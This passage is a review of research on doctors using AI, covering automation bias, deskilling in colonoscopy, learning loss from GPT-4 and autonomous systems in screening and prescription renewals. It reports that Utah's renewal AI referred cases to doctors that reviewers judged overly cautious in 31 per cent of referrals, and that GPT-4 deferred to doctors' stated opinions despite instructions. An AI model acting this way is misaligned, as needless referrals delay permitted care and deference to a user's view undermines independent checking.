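| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column gives direct estimates of *c*. Even the very experienced radiologists corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions, and the inexperienced ones corrected only about one in five. The suggestions therefore had a strong influence, but the exact figures come from an artificial situation in which 30 per cent of the later suggestions were wrong.

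Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists made nearly the opposite mistake by giving AI predictions too little weight. The experiment varied the information that came with each case. AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but information about the patient's circumstances, which the AI did not have, did. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent when the two overlapped.

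Suppose the software classifies the lung spot as harmless because it has a smooth edge, and the radiologist agrees for the same reason. She may feel twice as sure, but both conclusions rest on the same evidence. An older scan that the software was not given would be separate evidence.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) mathematically models what happens when a person ignores the overlap between her own information and the AI's. A person who combined the two perfectly would always add something. One who ignores the overlap does worse than the AI alone once the AI is accurate enough. If nearly all their information is the same, that happens as soon as the AI is more accurate than she is. The proof depends on the model's assumptions, but its conclusions fit the experimental results fairly well.

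Assigning review to senior staff may not solve a hospital's problem, because experience may protect against one kind of error without making someone better at using the AI overall. In the mammogram experiment, experience helped people resist wrong suggestions. But Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks and found that years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who benefited from assistance.

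### Doctors with language models

Doctors can ask a language model questions and read its arguments, which they can't do with software that marks a scan. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Half the doctors could use OpenAI's ChatGPT, running GPT-4, along with their usual reference sources, and half had only the usual sources. Graders who did not know each doctor's group scored the doctor's possible diagnoses, the evidence given for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

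The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, and those without it had 74 per cent. The estimated difference of 2 points could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

The doctors chose what to ask GPT-4 rather than reviewing a finished answer, while the researchers had carefully developed the instructions they gave it when it worked alone. A doctor who asked a narrow question may never have seen an answer that would have scored 92 per cent, so this result does not prove that doctors reject good advice.

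Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, removed much of this difficulty. They had 70 US doctors paste each whole case into a customised GPT-4, which gave its own diagnosis and could compare it with the doctor's. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion at the start averaged 85 per cent. Those who formed their own opinion first averaged 75 per cent before consulting the AI and 82 per cent afterwards. The AI alone averaged 87 per cent in the paper's main results, though the abstract gives 90. These doctors got much closer to the AI's score than those in the earlier trial, but there is no sign that they improved on it.

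In a second trial by Goh's group, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors decided how to treat or follow up patients in five written cases. According to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it and took about two minutes longer per case. A clinic might consider the higher score worth the extra time for hard cases, but not for simple ones such as a sore throat.

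In these trials the model's advice was mostly good. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested what happens when some of the advice is wrong. The researchers recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output. Each doctor had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

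Doctors offered unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9 per cent and those offered flawed ones 73.3 per cent, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the flawed advice affected only the three cases that contained it, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. The effect on a doctor who reads bad advice may be larger still, because only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

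The trial compares bad advice with good advice, so it cannot show whether the doctors would have done better with none. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in an earlier simulated study of 223 health professionals, wrong AI recommendations lowered their accuracy significantly below what they achieved unaided.

### Possible remedies

Kempt and Nagel recommended on ethical grounds that doctors judge a case before seeing the AI's answer, but there is little experimental evidence that this raises accuracy. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who judged first did no better overall than those who saw the AI's opinion at the start, and they did about 9 points worse on the final diagnosis and next steps. The trial is not a fair test of the rule's main purpose, because judging first should matter most when the AI is wrong, and the researchers did not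 plant errors in the AI's answers.

But the rule also has drawbacks. The radiologists in the knee study judged first, and then kept 238 wrong diagnoses that the AI could have corrected. Everett and colleagues also noticed that when the AI received the doctor's opinion with the case, it seemed to follow that opinion, even though they had told it to analyse the case independently. Having the AI analyse the case before the doctor enters her view should prevent this.

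Explanations appeal to designers because a doctor who can see the AI's reasons might notice when they are bad. The 2024 review found no significant effect of explanations on performance. The 2026 update found a larger gain over working alone when the AI gave explanations, but it compared separate experiments, which may have differed in other ways.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible reason for the disappointing results. Only 10 of the 74 papers in the 2024 review included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. Without this feedback, when the AI explained its answers, person and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). With feedback, they may have outperformed the better of the two (*g* = 0.30), but this estimate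 is very uncertain and based on only 24 results. No experiment varied only the feedback, so Berger and colleagues can't show that it caused the difference.

Their idea is still sensible, because people can hardly learn when to trust a system if they never find out when it was wrong. But it would be difficult to apply to the lung scan, where the right answer may emerge a year later in another doctor's clinic. A hospital could partly make up for this by having radiologists practise on old scans whose outcome it already knows.

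Displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference in the 2024 review either, but a recent trial suggests that a better-designed signal can help (Qazi and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*). The researchers gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them deliberately wrong. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic light. The researchers derived these ratings from three language models of different families. Doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

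This remedy has the most direct evidence of those here, because the researchers assigned it at random and tested it against planted errors. But the evidence comes from one preprint, which tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so either could have produced the effect. The remedy may also work less well in practice. Other models can catch an error that a researcher planted because they have no particular tendency to make the same one. They may well share the errors that ChatGPT makes by itself, and then the light would be green when it should be red.

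Training alone is not enough, given how far the trained doctors' scores fell in the 2025 trial. It may still help, but every doctor in that trial was trained, so nobody knows how untrained doctors would have done with the same flawed advice. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a randomised trial with 60 doctors, also enrolled people who were already trained, so it cannot isolate the effect of training either.

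The remaining option is to send only some cases to people. Suppose the software that is right about 980 of 1,000 scans flags 100 as doubtful, and is wrong about 12 of those. If the radiologist reviews only these 100, still with *c* = 0.40 and *w* = 0.02, she corrects about 5 errors and spoils about 2 right answers. Accuracy rises to 0.983, whereas reviewing all 1,000 scans would have lowered it to 0.968. However, nobody checks the other 900 scans, which contain 8 errors. The benefit depends on whether the flagged scans include enough of the software's errors.

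Agarwal and colleagues similarly argue from their experiment that, unless radiologists can learn to weigh AI predictions correctly, it is best to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. The 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI divided the work, again by comparing different experiments. The 2024 review had found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task in advance, too few to support a conclusion.

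A hospital could also show the AI's output to radiologists only in selected cases. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes a method that estimates how much information would reduce a person's errors and shows it only if the benefit is large enough. On benchmark data, this method beat both showing everything and showing nothing. With real users, the advantage varied by task, perhaps because people follow advice less when it arrives automatically than when they have asked for it. Calculations and some promising experiments therefore support showing AI output selectively, but they don't establish how well this works in screening programmes.

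### From written cases to patients

All the language-model trials above used vignettes, which are written summaries of a patient's case. With vignettes, researchers know the right answer, can plant an error in the AI's advice and can decide at random who sees the error, so any difference in scores has a clear cause. Together with the mammogram experiment, these trials are strong evidence that doctors often accept wrong advice they are free to reject.

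The study by Goh and colleagues doesn't show how often this harms patients. Whoever prepares a vignette has already selected the relevant facts, so the doctor doesn't have to interview a patient or notice what the referral letter left out. For this reason, Goh and colleagues warned that GPT-4's score of 92 per cent doesn't justify letting it diagnose patients without a doctor. They also scored written reasoning and gave partial credit, so a doctor can gain several points without changing the treatment.

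The frequency of errors is unrealistic too. Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half the cases, and a doctor whose software fails once in several hundred cases may be much less alert. On the other hand, a practising doctor can examine her patient again, order a test or ask a colleague, and she knows that carelessness could hurt someone. It is unclear which of these differences matters more, and a vignette study cannot resolve this.

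*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a randomised study in which an AI listened and made suggestions while doctors questioned a simulated patient. This is closer to ordinary practice than reading a summary on a screen, and the study found signs of overreliance here too.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a more reassuring result from a trial with real patients. It compared notes written by doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes by doctors who did not. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the recorded histories, examinations, diagnoses, tests and treatments did not differ significantly. The researchers took this as strong evidence that the doctors were not simply adopting what the chatbot wrote, but the notes would also be similar if the doctors had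 paid little attention to it. The trial gives no estimate of how many wrong answers those doctors would have caught, because nobody could responsibly plant errors in the care of real patients.

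## Does relying on AI weaken the skill needed to check it?

A radiologist can catch the software's mistakes because she has read thousands of scans herself. If software reads most of them, she gets less of that practice and may catch fewer mistakes. Her hospital could easily fail to notice her decline, since it affects results only when the software is wrong.

An experienced radiologist may lose an ability, which is deskilling in the ordinary sense. A trainee who has always worked with the software may never acquire that ability, or he may learn the wrong one, such as looking for the software's marks instead of cancers or copying a mistake the software makes regularly. The experienced radiologist could probably recover with practice, but the trainee has no earlier skill to recover, and if he has learned the wrong thing he may be quite confident in it.

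The philosopher Shannon Vallor extended this worry to moral skill in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2014). She compared moral skill to the practical knowledge of machinists and artisans, which lost its economic value when factories automated. She argued that people need moral skills to develop practical wisdom and good character, and that technology can weaken those skills or, less often so far, strengthen them. Her examples were automated weapons, new media and social robots. Green, in *Artificial intelligence decision making and moral deskilling*, applies the idea to AI, arguing that people lose moral skill through lack of practice when AI makes decisions for them.

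A doctor who has followed the software's recommendations for years might still read a scan well but have little practice weighing a frail patient's fear of a biopsy against a small chance of cancer. Vallor offered this as a hypothesis. It would be hard to test because moral skill, unlike skill at finding growths in the bowel, has no agreed score.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist inspects the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the proportion of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves.

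*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines how doctors who regularly used AI in colonoscopy performed without it. Four Polish centres had introduced an AI system in late 2021 as part of a trial in which the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after the system arrived. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies with the system in place, to give the doctors time to get used to it. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

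Before they began using AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, when working without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower. The rate fell at all four centres. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, so the endoscopists may mostly have missed less threatening growths.

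With the AI switched on, the rate was 25.3 per cent. This was higher than the 22.4 per cent with it switched off but lower than the 28.4 per cent these doctors had achieved before they had any AI, though the latter difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues point out that randomised trials of AI in colonoscopy might exaggerate its benefit if the doctors in the comparison group also use AI on other days and have got worse without it.

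### Objections to the study

The endoscopists did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argued in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that tiredness or a fuller schedule could explain the fall in detection. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase in colonoscopies to the suspension of Poland's screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They accept that the increase may have affected the result. The study had no records of how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel, which would have shown whether they were hurrying.

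The trial's schedule determined which days had AI, but nobody randomised patients between the earlier and later periods, and the two groups differed. Budzyń and colleagues note that the later group included more men and more sedated patients, both of which should have raised the detection rate. But the later patients were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it, and the analysis adjusted for age only by separating patients under 60 from the rest. The two centres with the highest rates at the start also had the largest falls. Part of those falls could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one.

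Osmani also doubted that doctors with more than 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. This seems plausible. An endoscopist who has got used to waiting for a box on the screen will miss growths when no box appears, even if she could still find them by searching as she used to. This is no better for patients, but a habit should be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

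Several doctors wrote to the journal about the Polish study. Three of the researchers replied that their work was hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials to find out whether the effect is real. Their reply was printed with a letter from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) that has the same title as the study.

### Norway and Japan

A larger study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), has since found no such fall. It followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven were inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. The study measured the proportion of examinations that found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

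| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (any adenoma) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, on days when the AI was off |
| Norway, experienced (growth of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after its removal |
| Norway, inexperienced (growth of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after its removal |

In Norway, only the inexperienced doctors improved by a statistically significant amount with AI. After they stopped using AI, the experienced doctors' odds of finding a growth were 0.93 times what they had been before they started (95 per cent confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The interval excludes a fall as large as the Polish study's estimate, but a smaller fall remains possible.

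Both results may be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues, who include one of the Polish study's authors, suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian measure also excludes growths smaller than 5 millimetres, so it would not show a decline if a doctor had begun to miss only adenomas below that size.

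*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,356 examinations in rooms with AI to the same number in rooms without it, over three years at a hospital in Japan. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high rates seemed to improve. But doctors may improve over three years for many reasons, which could hide some loss of skill from relying on AI. In *Reply to Henry and East* (February 2026), the same researchers say that studies of deskilling differ too much in length, population and method to allow a firm conclusion.

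Even if the effect fades after the AI is removed, that would be little help to a hospital that uses AI every day, because its doctors never stop using it. All three studies measured how well doctors find growths when the AI is off. A reviewer needs a related but different skill, noticing what the AI has missed while it is on, and that skill could weaken faster or more slowly.

### Learners who never acquire the skill

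The inexperienced Norwegians showed no clear gain or loss after the AI was removed, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. But by then they were almost two years into the study, and trainees would normally have improved in that time. Three of the seven also did 25 examinations or fewer in the final phase. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those who learned conventionally. The study looked back at only six endoscopists, so differences between individuals could easily account for the result.

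Much stronger evidence comes from school mathematics, where researchers could assign access to AI at random. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment took place in about fifty classrooms in the autumn of 2023, with four 90-minute sessions covering about 15 per cent of the course.

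In each session, students first used their notes and textbook to solve practice problems on material they had already covered in class. One group could also use GPT Base, a plain chat interface to GPT-4. A second group could use GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but was instructed to give hints rather than answers. Teachers gave input on those instructions. The third group had no AI. Then everyone took an exam on their own, without AI, notes or textbook.

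| Group | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

If the students without AI averaged 60 marks in the exam, a 17 per cent reduction would mean an average of about 50 for the GPT Base group. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, suggests an explanation based on an analysis of the conversations. Students often asked GPT Base for the solution and copied it, while those with GPT Tutor more often asked for help or tried an answer themselves. The GPT Base students did not think they had learned less.

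GPT Tutor avoided the harm, but students who more than doubled their practice scores with it still did no better in the exam than those who had only a textbook. So teachers and hospital supervisors can't tell how much a learner can do alone if they see only work done with AI. The experiment took place at one school, and it tested students soon after they practised, so it doesn't show how long the disadvantage lasts.

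Later research points in both directions. According to the education research centre FutureEd, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper that has not been peer reviewed, adds to the evidence that students use AI to skip the thinking that produces learning. But *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024) reports an experiment with 274 people in which those who got maths help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 per cent, compared with 1.85 per cent for those who got no help. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* (2026) found that AI could support students' control of their own learning when it was not allowed to supply answers. These findings fit the Turkish experiment reasonably well if the effect of AI on learning depends on whether learners still have to do the work.

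A more capable model won't necessarily solve the problem, since it gives students better answers to copy. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026), which pooled many earlier studies, found no significant difference in student learning between ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, but both models are now old.

There is even less evidence on early-career researchers. A doctoral student who lets a model write her statistical analysis is in a similar position to the students with GPT Base, and may later be unable to spot a wrong analysis. But she has to defend the work to a supervisor and examiners, so she has a reason to understand it that a school pupil copying a practice answer doesn't have.

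### What doctors fear

US doctors appear to worry more about trainees losing skills than about losing their own. The AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) questioned 1,692 US physicians in January and early February. According to the AMA's announcement, 81 per cent used AI in their practices, up from 38 per cent in 2023. Fierce Healthcare reports that 88 per cent had some concern about skill loss and 70 per cent worried about current medical students and residents (doctors in specialist training). Only 28 per cent were concerned about losing skills themselves, compared with 35 per cent of early-career doctors.

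These figures measure how worried doctors were, and nobody tested their skills. The difference between 70 and 28 per cent might mean that doctors correctly see trainees as more vulnerable, or that they find it easier to imagine a weakness in others. The Turkish students didn't notice that they had learned less, which is a reason not to be too reassured by the lower figure.

### Skills that people can afford to lose

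Doctors have given up skills before without harming patients. Most could not count blood cells under a microscope as well as a laboratory technician once did, and patients are safer now that machines do the counting. Van de Sande and colleagues reply to the Polish study with a similar argument. They describe "skill reallocation", in which an endoscopist who can rely on AI to spot growths gives more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each growth. They compare this shift to the changes that followed calculators and autopilot, and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent or wrong.

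People can safely lose a skill when the tool that replaces it is reliable, a fallback exists, and they can catch the tool's errors some other way. Counting blood cells by hand is one such skill. The machine that does it is reliable, and the laboratory can check it against samples with known values. If it breaks down, another machine can do the count. A doctor can suspect an error without counting cells herself, because she can see when the result doesn't fit the patient.

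Colonoscopy meets the last of these conditions poorly. An endoscopist must search the bowel wall herself to find a growth that the AI has missed, and the AI makes that skill less necessary. She must also rely on it if the system fails. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in another letter to the journal, cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled less over the bowel wall when AI was on, and they fear that trainees will learn to look for markings rather than growths. The radiologist with the lung scan is in the same position if reading the images is the only way to find errors in the draft.

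The comparison with autopilot is also less reassuring than van de Sande and colleagues suggest. In their reply, the Polish researchers cite research on pilots whose manual skills declined with too much automation. Bastani and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration advised pilots to use autopilot less for this reason. Autopilot is very reliable, but when it fails in flight, safety depends on the pilot still being able to fly manually.

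### Protecting the skill

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend "AI-off practice", meaning periods of ordinary work or simulation with the system disabled. Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend the same for trainees, along with formal tests of competence. Neither letter cites a trial showing that this preserves skill, and the Polish study gives reason to doubt that it would. After AI was introduced, the endoscopists still did almost half of their examinations without it, and detection fell in those examinations. If AI caused the fall, a few days without it each week may not be enough to prevent one.

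Longer periods without AI might work better, which would fit the Norwegian result, and so might practice with feedback. In a simulation with known growths, an endoscopist would learn at once what she had missed, and no patient would have to go without the AI. Keeping the AI available to patients matters most when the doctor is a trainee, since in Norway it was the inexperienced doctors who found more with AI than without it.

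Hospitals could also audit performance with and without AI separately, as van de Sande and colleagues propose. An audit can reveal a decline across a department, but auditors would struggle to identify which doctor had declined. An auditor would need about 800 of one endoscopist's unaided colonoscopies from before AI was introduced, and 800 from after, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in her detection rate from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The Polish endoscopists averaged about 42 each in the first period. A test on recorded cases with known answers would give a result much sooner, at least for the visual part of the skill.

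Software design can also help, as GPT Tutor did by making students attempt the problem. Software for trainee radiologists could similarly show its marks only after the trainee has recorded his own reading. Experiments have found little evidence that judging first makes doctors more accurate on the current case, but it gives them practice on every scan, and some feedback if they then see the marks. The drawback is that reading takes longer.

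## What happens when AI advises doctors, and when it acts in their place?

At Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, a tool called AI Consult comments on a clinician's decision only after she has entered it in the patient's record. Penda built the tool on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each time the clinician completes a step, such as the diagnosis or the treatment plan, the tool checks it and shows a green, yellow or red light. She can ignore a yellow comment but has to open a red one before she continues. Even then, she can keep her original decision.

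In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, who include OpenAI staff, compared clinicians who had the AI Consult tool with clinicians who didn't, over 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Independent doctors rated a sample of the visits and found that the clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors.

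Here the AI reviews the clinician's work instead of the other way around, and its corrections take effect only if the clinician accepts them. Early on, clinicians often left red warnings unresolved, but they did so less after Penda coached them and tracked their responses. They also set off fewer red warnings as the study went on. They may have been learning medicine from the tool, or partly learning to write notes that didn't trigger its warnings.

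The doctors who rated the visits worked from the notes, so better record-keeping could account for some of the improvement. When Penda later asked patients how they were, 3.8 per cent of those in the AI group and 4.3 per cent of the others said they felt no better, a difference that could be due to chance. The study is good evidence that advising clinicians after they make a decision can improve the decisions they record in busy clinics, but much weaker evidence that patients get well sooner.

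### One radiologist instead of two

Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, so software can take over one of the readings while a radiologist still looks at every scan. In the Swedish MASAI trial, software gave each mammogram a cancer-risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms scoring 9 or lower, and two read those scoring 10. The researchers randomly assigned women to this arrangement or to the usual two radiologists working without AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The reading counts below come from an earlier report on the trial.

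| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some grow too slowly ever to cause harm. A better test is the rate of interval cancers, which are found between screenings, often because the woman notices a lump, and include cancers that the radiologists missed. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The ratio was 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the fall could be due to chance. But the researchers aimed to rule out an increase of 20 per cent or more, and they did. A screening programme can therefore drop most of its second readings without missing many more cancers,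 at least with this software and radiologists like these.

At least one radiologist read every woman's scan in the trial, but the software decided whether a second would read it. Nobody signs off on that decision, just as nobody signs off on the ranking of scans in a queue. The trial tested the software's scores and marks together, so it cannot show how well a single radiologist would do without the marks.

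The German PRAIM study was larger and closer to everyday practice. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann and colleagues, 2025) reports its results for 463,094 women screened at 12 sites. Two radiologists still read every mammogram. The software labelled some mammograms as normal, and it prompted radiologists to look again if they had passed one it rated highly suspicious. Screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one radiologist used the software and 5.7 when neither did. The share of women called back for further tests was no higher with the software.

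In PRAIM, radiologists chose whether to use the software for each mammogram, and they used it more often for those it had labelled normal. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this and for which radiologists did the reading, but researchers can adjust only for differences they have recorded. If radiologists tended to open the software when they had more time, that time may explain some of the extra cancers they found. In MASAI, women were randomly assigned to screening with or without AI, so the two groups should have differed in little else, and the researchers can conclude that the new arrangement caused the extra detections. PRAIM provides weaker evidence of cause, but it does show that many ordinary screening units used AI without finding fewer cancers or recalling more women, which a trial in one country's programme could not show. PRAIM had no results on interval cancers.

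### Eye screening without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. Early treatment prevents much of the loss, but many people with diabetes miss the yearly examination that would catch the damage. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a system that diagnoses this damage from photographs of the eyes without a doctor reading them. Staff at a primary care clinic take the photographs, and the system either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor to use, it gives no diagnosis.

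In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the system on 900 patients at 10 primary care sites. They compared its results with those of an independent reading centre, which had more detailed images. The system detected 87.2 per cent of the patients who had more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of those who didn't. At these rates, if 200 of 1,000 patients had more than mild disease, the system would refer about 174 of them and miss about 26. It would also refer about 74 of the other 800.

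The specialist who sees the referred patients will discover the 74 false alarms. Nobody reviews the 26 missed cases until the next yearly test, so the system relies on the disease usually progressing slowly enough that a year's delay is tolerable. The fair comparison for the AI examination is often no examination at all. In the ACCESS trial, Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an autonomous AI examination at their clinic visit or a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone offered the AI examination had it, but only 22 per cent of those referred completed an eye examination within six months.

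The developer, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the system's errors when clinics use it as intended, as AMA policy asks of companies that make autonomous systems. This seems right, because the primary care doctor who orders the test usually can't read retinal photographs and could otherwise be blamed for mistakes she had no way to catch. The developer's liability covers only the diagnosis, though, so a patient who never goes to the specialist's appointment has no claim against the company.

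### Prescription renewals in Utah

An eye-screening system refers patients to a doctor when it finds disease, but an AI in Utah has begun to make decisions that lead directly to treatment. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend some rules for a company that wants to test a product, and it did so for Doctronic, which offers an AI health assistant and video visits with doctors. In the pilot, which opened in January 2026, patients can use the AI to renew prescriptions that a doctor has already written.

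The Utah Department of Commerce's launch announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), called the system autonomous but also quoted a state senator's assurance that automation "supports, rather than replaces, human judgment". Which description is correct depends on the phase of the pilot. The pilot's terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 although it is titled a draft.

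A patient proves her identity and photographs the bottle or label. The system looks up her current prescription in a national pharmacy database. It asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, whether she has had side effects, what else she takes and whether she has had the blood tests she needs. If it finds nothing wrong, it approves a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply. It cannot start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It must pass complicated or contradictory cases to a doctor, and the patient or the pharmacist can ask for a doctor at any point.

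| Phase | Renewals it covers | What a doctor does |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Reviews each before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Reviews each afterwards |
| Three | All later ones | Reviews 5 to 10 per cent each month |

Phase one has a human in the loop, which is the fifth level on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. From phase two, the AI acts on a renewal before a doctor knows about it, so it replaces the doctor's judgment. The state has since made it harder to move to phase two. Each group of medicines must now reach 250 renewals separately, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy must approve the move, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

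The list has 191 drugs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Many are low-risk, such as vitamins and allergy tablets, but it also includes antidepressants and the blood thinner apixaban. The state later removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and a headache remedy containing the sedative butalbital from the original list.

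### The results so far

In May the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. In the other 9 per cent, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor looked at the case. Counting both reviews, doctors approved 97 per cent of the recommendations. The AI sent the other 28 per cent of cases to a doctor, and doctors considered 31 per cent of these referrals overly cautious.

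At these rates, out of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend 720 renewals. The first doctor would approve about 655 of them and question the other 65, including about 22 that would not satisfy the second doctor either. The AI would refer the remaining 280 patients to a doctor, about 87 of them unnecessarily. The state's office, quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, called such overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

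The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. They also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could not easily notice a question it had failed to ask. They saw the AI's recommendation every time, so automation bias may have raised the rate of agreement.

The 97 per cent figure is also weak because a second doctor looked at a renewal only when the first had questioned it, so a second opinion could raise the rate of agreement but never lower it. Jongsma and Sand made the same objection to Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Medical Licensing Board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other. This is a fairer comparison, but two doctors who rely on the same incomplete history can agree and both be wrong.

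According to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions*, the state said before the pilot that the AI's recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99 per cent of cases, a finding that critics say was not peer reviewed. Doctronic's proposal describes such a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, which two of the company's founders helped to write. The treatment plans matched in 99.2 per cent of cases, but the leading diagnosis matched in only 81 per cent. The study provides little evidence about renewals, because treating a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on a drug.

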